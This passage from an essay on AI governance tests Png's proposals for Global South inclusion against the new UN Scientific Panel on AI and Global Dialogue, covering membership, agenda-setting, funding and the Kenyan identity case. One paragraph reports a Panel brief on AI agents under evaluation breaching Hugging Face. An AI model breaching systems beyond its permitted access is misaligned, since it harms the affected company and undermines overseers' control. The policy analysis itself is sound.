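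Adan thinks these arguments have merit but that policymakers underrate the case for inclusion, which Adan bases mostly on the North's own interests. AI capabilities spread, so one country that fails to control tools useful for making biological weapons could endanger everyone. Governments that have a say early are more likely to stay committed, and ones that are left out may join a rival coalition around China. Adan attributes the apparent failure of the Multilateral Agreement on Investment and the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement to mistrust among the countries that were excluded. Adan also gives an ethical reason for inclusion, that the rules will affect countries that had no part in writing them.

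Png and Adan agree on inclusion as the first step but would probably judge its success differently. If Southern states willingly joined and kept an agreement on weapons risks, that would meet most of Adan's aims. It could also be a clear case of the paradox of participation if those states had wanted to discuss something else. Adan does give Northern ministers a selfish reason to act, whereas Png argues for redistributing power mainly for the sake of justice and a better understanding of harm. The paper has little on why those who hold that power would give it up.

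Another objection is that seats matter less than technical capability. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, write that it is easy to get developing countries onto a list of signatories. They argue that inclusion becomes structural when those countries can evaluate models, regulate what they buy, build datasets and get computing power. Cai and Guan want a multilateral fund to build these capabilities and contract terms that stop foreign suppliers from locking customers in.

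They also warn against "Southern romanticism", meaning defending the South's right to speak while overlooking how much its members differ in capability and interests. India can use its diplomacy and large market to influence the rules, while many small island states depend on templates from UNESCO or regional organisations.

Png would accept much of this. In the 2022 paper, Png calls infrastructure and control over data essential if Southern countries are to benefit from AI, and warns against idealising the South. But Png also borrows the sociologist Ruha Benjamin's idea of "techno-benevolence", in which technology meant to reduce inequality deepens dependence instead. Aid with computing power could have that effect. Greater capability also doesn't determine who chooses the topics for discussion, and Cai and Guan themselves say that unequal influence in multilateral bodies limits developing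 countries' power to set agendas. A regulator needs to be able to test models to contribute much at an international meeting, but that ability is of little use there if the meeting is about something else.

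## The roles Png proposes, tested on today's UN bodies

Png proposes giving Southern governments, researchers, companies and civil society formal roles in AI governance, rather than including them without power. In the three roles the 2022 paper describes, Southern participants would challenge rules that shut them out, interpret the harms of AI with recognised authority, and supply other ways of governing. Png says governance bodies must work out the details with the people who will hold these roles, which may be why the paper offers no voting rules, budgets or membership plans.

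### Challenging rules and interpreting harms

Southern states and activists have long contested international law, trade agreements, patent rules and the terms on which governments buy technology. Png treats this opposition as a role that global governance needs. Activists outside government fill it by reverse-engineering statistical models, campaigning for moratoriums on facial recognition, bringing test cases to court, and drafting policy with affected communities.

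The role of interpreting harms is about who counts as an expert. Png argues that elite institutions in Western Europe, North America and China get too much credibility when they define a harm and its remedy, and that the people harmed get too little. For example, expert-led processes exclude data labellers as "unskilled", although labellers know things that regulators need to know to protect them. Unions such as UNI Global Union and research projects such as Fairwork already bring that knowledge into policy. But a body could listen to labellers and still make the same decisions, so this role needs the third role to have much effect.

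### Acting inside, outside and beyond institutions

For the third role, Png borrows a classification from Stefania Milan, a scholar of digital activism, who distinguishes action inside, outside and beyond the institutions that hold power.

Within international bodies, Png wants co-governance, in which affected groups share in decisions rather than only advise. Png cites programmes in Brazil, Mexico, India and the United States that gave citizens direct access to state institutions, in areas from city budgets to police reform. Png also wants more accountability, because the councils that run international bodies consist mainly of officials and answer to no elected leaders or parliament. Civil society groups partly fill this gap by monitoring policy, joining reviews and publicising what the bodies do, and Png wants the bodies to pay them for this work. The citizen programmes are encouraging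 precedents, but they come from governments that have budgets to share and voters to answer to, and an international forum may have neither.

Png classes coalitions such as the Group of 77 and the Non-Aligned Movement as "outside" bodies, which let Southern governments negotiate together, build skills and reduce their dependence on the North. Png reports that these coalitions represent two-thirds of UN members and 55% of the world's population. Png also cites the scholar Ulises Mejias's 2020 proposal for a Non-Aligned Technology Movement, which would help developing countries move to technologies that support their self-determination. "Outside" is an odd label for the Group of 77, which does much of its bargaining within the UN and has enough members to win most votes in the General Assembly.

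Outside institutions, communities build their own technology or refuse to use what others offer. Png's examples include free software, counter-surveillance and local ownership of data. She says little about how well these work or how large they could grow. A community that owns its data can set terms for its use, but may still have to rent computing power from the companies it wants to avoid.

### The Kenyan identity case

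Png's main example of conflict between a Southern state and its citizens is the dispute over Kenya's digital identity scheme, the National Integrated Identity Management System. Two civil society groups, the Nubian Rights Forum and the Kenya Human Rights Commission, took the government to court, arguing that the system violated constitutional rights to privacy, equality and non-discrimination. The forum represents Kenya's Nubian minority, whose members have often struggled to get identity papers. A scheme that requires registration for public services could shut them out. In January 2020 Kenya's High Court ruled that the government could go ahead only after enacting a proper regulatory framework, and it barred the collection of DNA and GPS coordinates.

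If a UN body had asked at the time for the Southern view of digital identity, Kenya's government could have called the system an exercise of self-determination, while the forum would have called it discrimination. Both are Southern. Png's role of challenging exclusionary rules favours the forum, but the case for coalitions of Southern states favours the government. Png writes that tensions between states and citizens need strategic attention, but gives no rule for deciding whom to believe.

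The government had an electoral mandate, but it was also running the system, which made it an unreliable source on the harm. The forum was unelected, but a minority can be right about discrimination even if it loses every vote. One way to apply Png's proposal would be to let governments speak for their countries on matters between states, such as patents or connection fees, and to give affected groups their own right to object when their government buys or runs the system. This division is an inference from the paper, which does not state it, and it would leave hard cases, such as a mine that earns revenue for the state and pollutes a village's water.

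The Kenyan groups could cite a constitution and go to a court that could order their government to change course, but people who object to the work of an international AI body usually have no comparable law or court to turn to.

### How the UN created the Panel and the Dialogue

The UN now has two permanent AI bodies on which to test Png's ideas. The UN General Assembly founded both on 26 August 2025 through its resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who summarise existing research in an annual report and shorter briefs. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting of up to two days for governments, companies, researchers and civil society. Both cover only non-military AI, and neither makes or enforces rules, according to the panel's *FAQ*.

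Member states had been negotiating the terms since January 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. Oweke gives an account from the Southern side in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. The article doesn't name the bloc, but the Group of 77 has that many members.

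The bloc wanted governments to have a limited channel for guiding the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger say in nominating its experts. Northern governments fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. States widely agreed on protecting the Panel from big technology companies, but they could not agree on detailed operating principles, so they adopted a vague text and left the Panel to write its own rules of procedure.

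The bloc did not win its main demand. At the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, governments help to define the questions and approve the summaries. A similar arrangement for AI would have given the South's large majority some control over what the Panel studies. However, it would also have given the United States and China a way to influence it, and it could have been very slow, since the IPCC takes six to seven years over each assessment. The Kenyan case is another reason for caution, because giving Southern governments more power does not always help the people a system harms gain power themselves.

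Secretary-General António Guterres chose the Panel's members from more than 2,600 applicants and submitted a list of 40 names to the General Assembly. The Assembly approved it on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay called for the "fair inclusion of developing countries" and regretted that a vote was needed. The United States had requested the vote, calling the Panel and the Dialogue an overreach of the UN's mandate. Paraguay also voted against the list, and Tunisia abstained. Both belong to the Group of 77, so the South's main coalition did not speak for all its members.

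By nationality, the membership looks fairly balanced. The list in the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) gives these totals for the UN's regional groups:

| UN regional group | Members |
|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the United States, Canada and Australia) | 15 |
| Asia-Pacific | 10 |
| Africa | 8 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 4 |
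| Eastern Europe | 3 |

Africa holds a fifth of the seats, close to its share of the world's population. The Asia-Pacific group holds a quarter, which is less than half of its population share. About half the members come from the Global South if China, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates count as Southern.

Their workplaces are less balanced. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that over half of the members work in Europe or North America, nine of them in the United States. Oweke adds that four members work mainly for big American technology firms. One of them is an Ethiopian researcher at Microsoft, according to CTV News' *Filipina Nobel laureate, Canadian tech pioneer named to UN's AI panel*. Someone who works for a foreign company or university may still know conditions at home well, so neither count reliably shows whose concerns the Panel will take up.

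By late 2026 both bodies had done some work. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March and elected two co-chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipina journalist Maria Ressa. It published the preliminary report in July. In September it issued its first brief, on a breach of the AI company Hugging Face by AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI. The Panel announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

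The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 1,000 other organisations took part, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. That is a much wider membership than that of the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI.

### Who sets the agenda

The Panel and the Dialogue perform unevenly on Png's criteria for structural reform, which are control of agendas, decisions and resources. This judgement is based on Png's criteria, but Png is not known to have made it.

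The Dialogue comes closest to Png's proposals in how it sets its agenda. Each year the President of the General Assembly appoints one Co-Chair from a developing country and one from a developed country, and the two choose the main topics. In 2026 the Co-Chairs were El Salvador and Estonia. Digital Watch's *UN invites leaders for AI governance dialogue* reports that they picked four themes, including AI divides, and invited states and other participants to help chair the discussions. A Southern government therefore had an equal say in choosing the topics, which a seat alone would not give it.

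The founding resolution limited the Co-Chairs' choice by listing seven subjects for the Dialogue. None of them mentions minerals, data labelling or patents, but one, the "social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications" of AI, is broad enough to include all three if a Co-Chair wants to raise them.

The Panel can choose the subjects of its briefs, but it is less clear how it ranks its priorities. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) criticize the preliminary report for putting the most advanced AI and catastrophic risk first and giving much less attention to inequality and the harms of existing systems. They think these priorities resemble the research interests of some prominent members. The September brief on loss of control fits that pattern, though it was also a response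 to a serious incident.

Still, several of Png's concerns made it into the report. The Panel writes that the AI divide is about the capacity to influence AI as well as access to it. It also finds that the environmental harms of AI fall disproportionately on the Global South, and calls the geopolitics of critical minerals "underexamined". This is some evidence that a mixed membership can widen the agenda, though the report doesn't show who raised these points.

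The Panel's mandate may be a bigger obstacle than its membership. The Panel can only summarise existing research, and it says that the evidence on AI's effects comes mostly from rich, English-speaking settings. If nobody has funded a study of data labellers' pay in Nairobi, the Panel has little to summarise on the subject. Labellers are also unlikely to become members, because the resolution requires "outstanding expertise in artificial intelligence and related fields". They would need researchers to speak for them, which would give them less authority than Png wants affected people to have.

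### Who decides

The Panel's members control its text. They publish by broad consensus, and the UN does not review their findings. But Guterres selected the candidates, and he recommended exactly as many people as there were seats. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole. Ukraine objected to the Russian expert but could not reject that one name, and it abstained. Southern governments had enough votes to reject the list, but they could not choose other people.

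The Dialogue's main product so far is its Co-Chairs' summary. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists the areas where the Co-Chairs saw agreement starting to form, including the gaps in infrastructure, data and skills that affect which countries can develop and govern AI. The summary doesn't commit any government to closing those gaps.

The next session, in New York in May 2027, could have more effect. Its Co-Chairs must hold consultations between governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance. They must take other participants' contributions into account, but only governments will set the priorities. Civil society would therefore advise governments rather than co-govern in Png's sense. The General Assembly may also reconsider the terms of both bodies when it reviews the Global Digital Compact at its session starting in September 2027.

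A more basic problem is that these bodies have little power to share. The Panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025, and that many decisions about training data, safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". A UN forum could share control of its agenda and votes with perfect fairness without affecting those decisions. Png recognises corporate power, but a body can meet criteria designed for governance bodies and still change very little.

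### Who pays

The two bodies rely on existing UN resources and on voluntary contributions, which the resolution says must be public. The Panel's named donors are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropy, none of them from the Global South. The Panel's report does not give the amounts or conditions of their support. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel warns about the exclusion of the South while rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support its work. They say this does not prove that donors have influenced the Panel, and recommend pooled funding so that no government's money is tied to a particular piece of work.

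In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, Ahmed (2026) makes the more serious allegation that the Panel has close ties to donors who financed the AI companies it has assessed. According to the headline, the UN has acknowledged "conflicts" of interest. A conflict of interest justifies closer scrutiny, but it does not show that anyone changed a finding.

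Money also affects who can attend the Dialogue. The resolution encourages donors to pay for travel by participants from developing countries, but does not require it. This falls short of Png's demand that global bodies pay civil society for its work. The South Centre told the Geneva session that governments need to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress (*First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, 2026).

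Guterres has proposed a Global Fund on AI, which the Panel says may help countries pool the money, data and computing power they need. Png's third criterion would apply to the fund's board. What the fund buys would also matter. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It* notes that a domestic data centre may still run on Nvidia chips, American cloud services and OpenAI models. A country could therefore get more computing power without much more control.

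### The summit in New Delhi

Governments also discuss AI at summits outside the UN, such as the AI Impact Summit that India hosted in February 2026. According to Digital Watch's *Leaders' Plenary* (2026), Prime Minister Narendra Modi called for respect for data sovereignty and for transparent safety rules. Brazil warned that a few countries hold most of the world's computing power. By Png's criteria, hosting the summit gave the South more power to set the agenda, but this mainly benefited India, which has far more influence than most of the South. A host's control also ends with the summit, while the Dialogue's rule on Co-Chairs applies every year.
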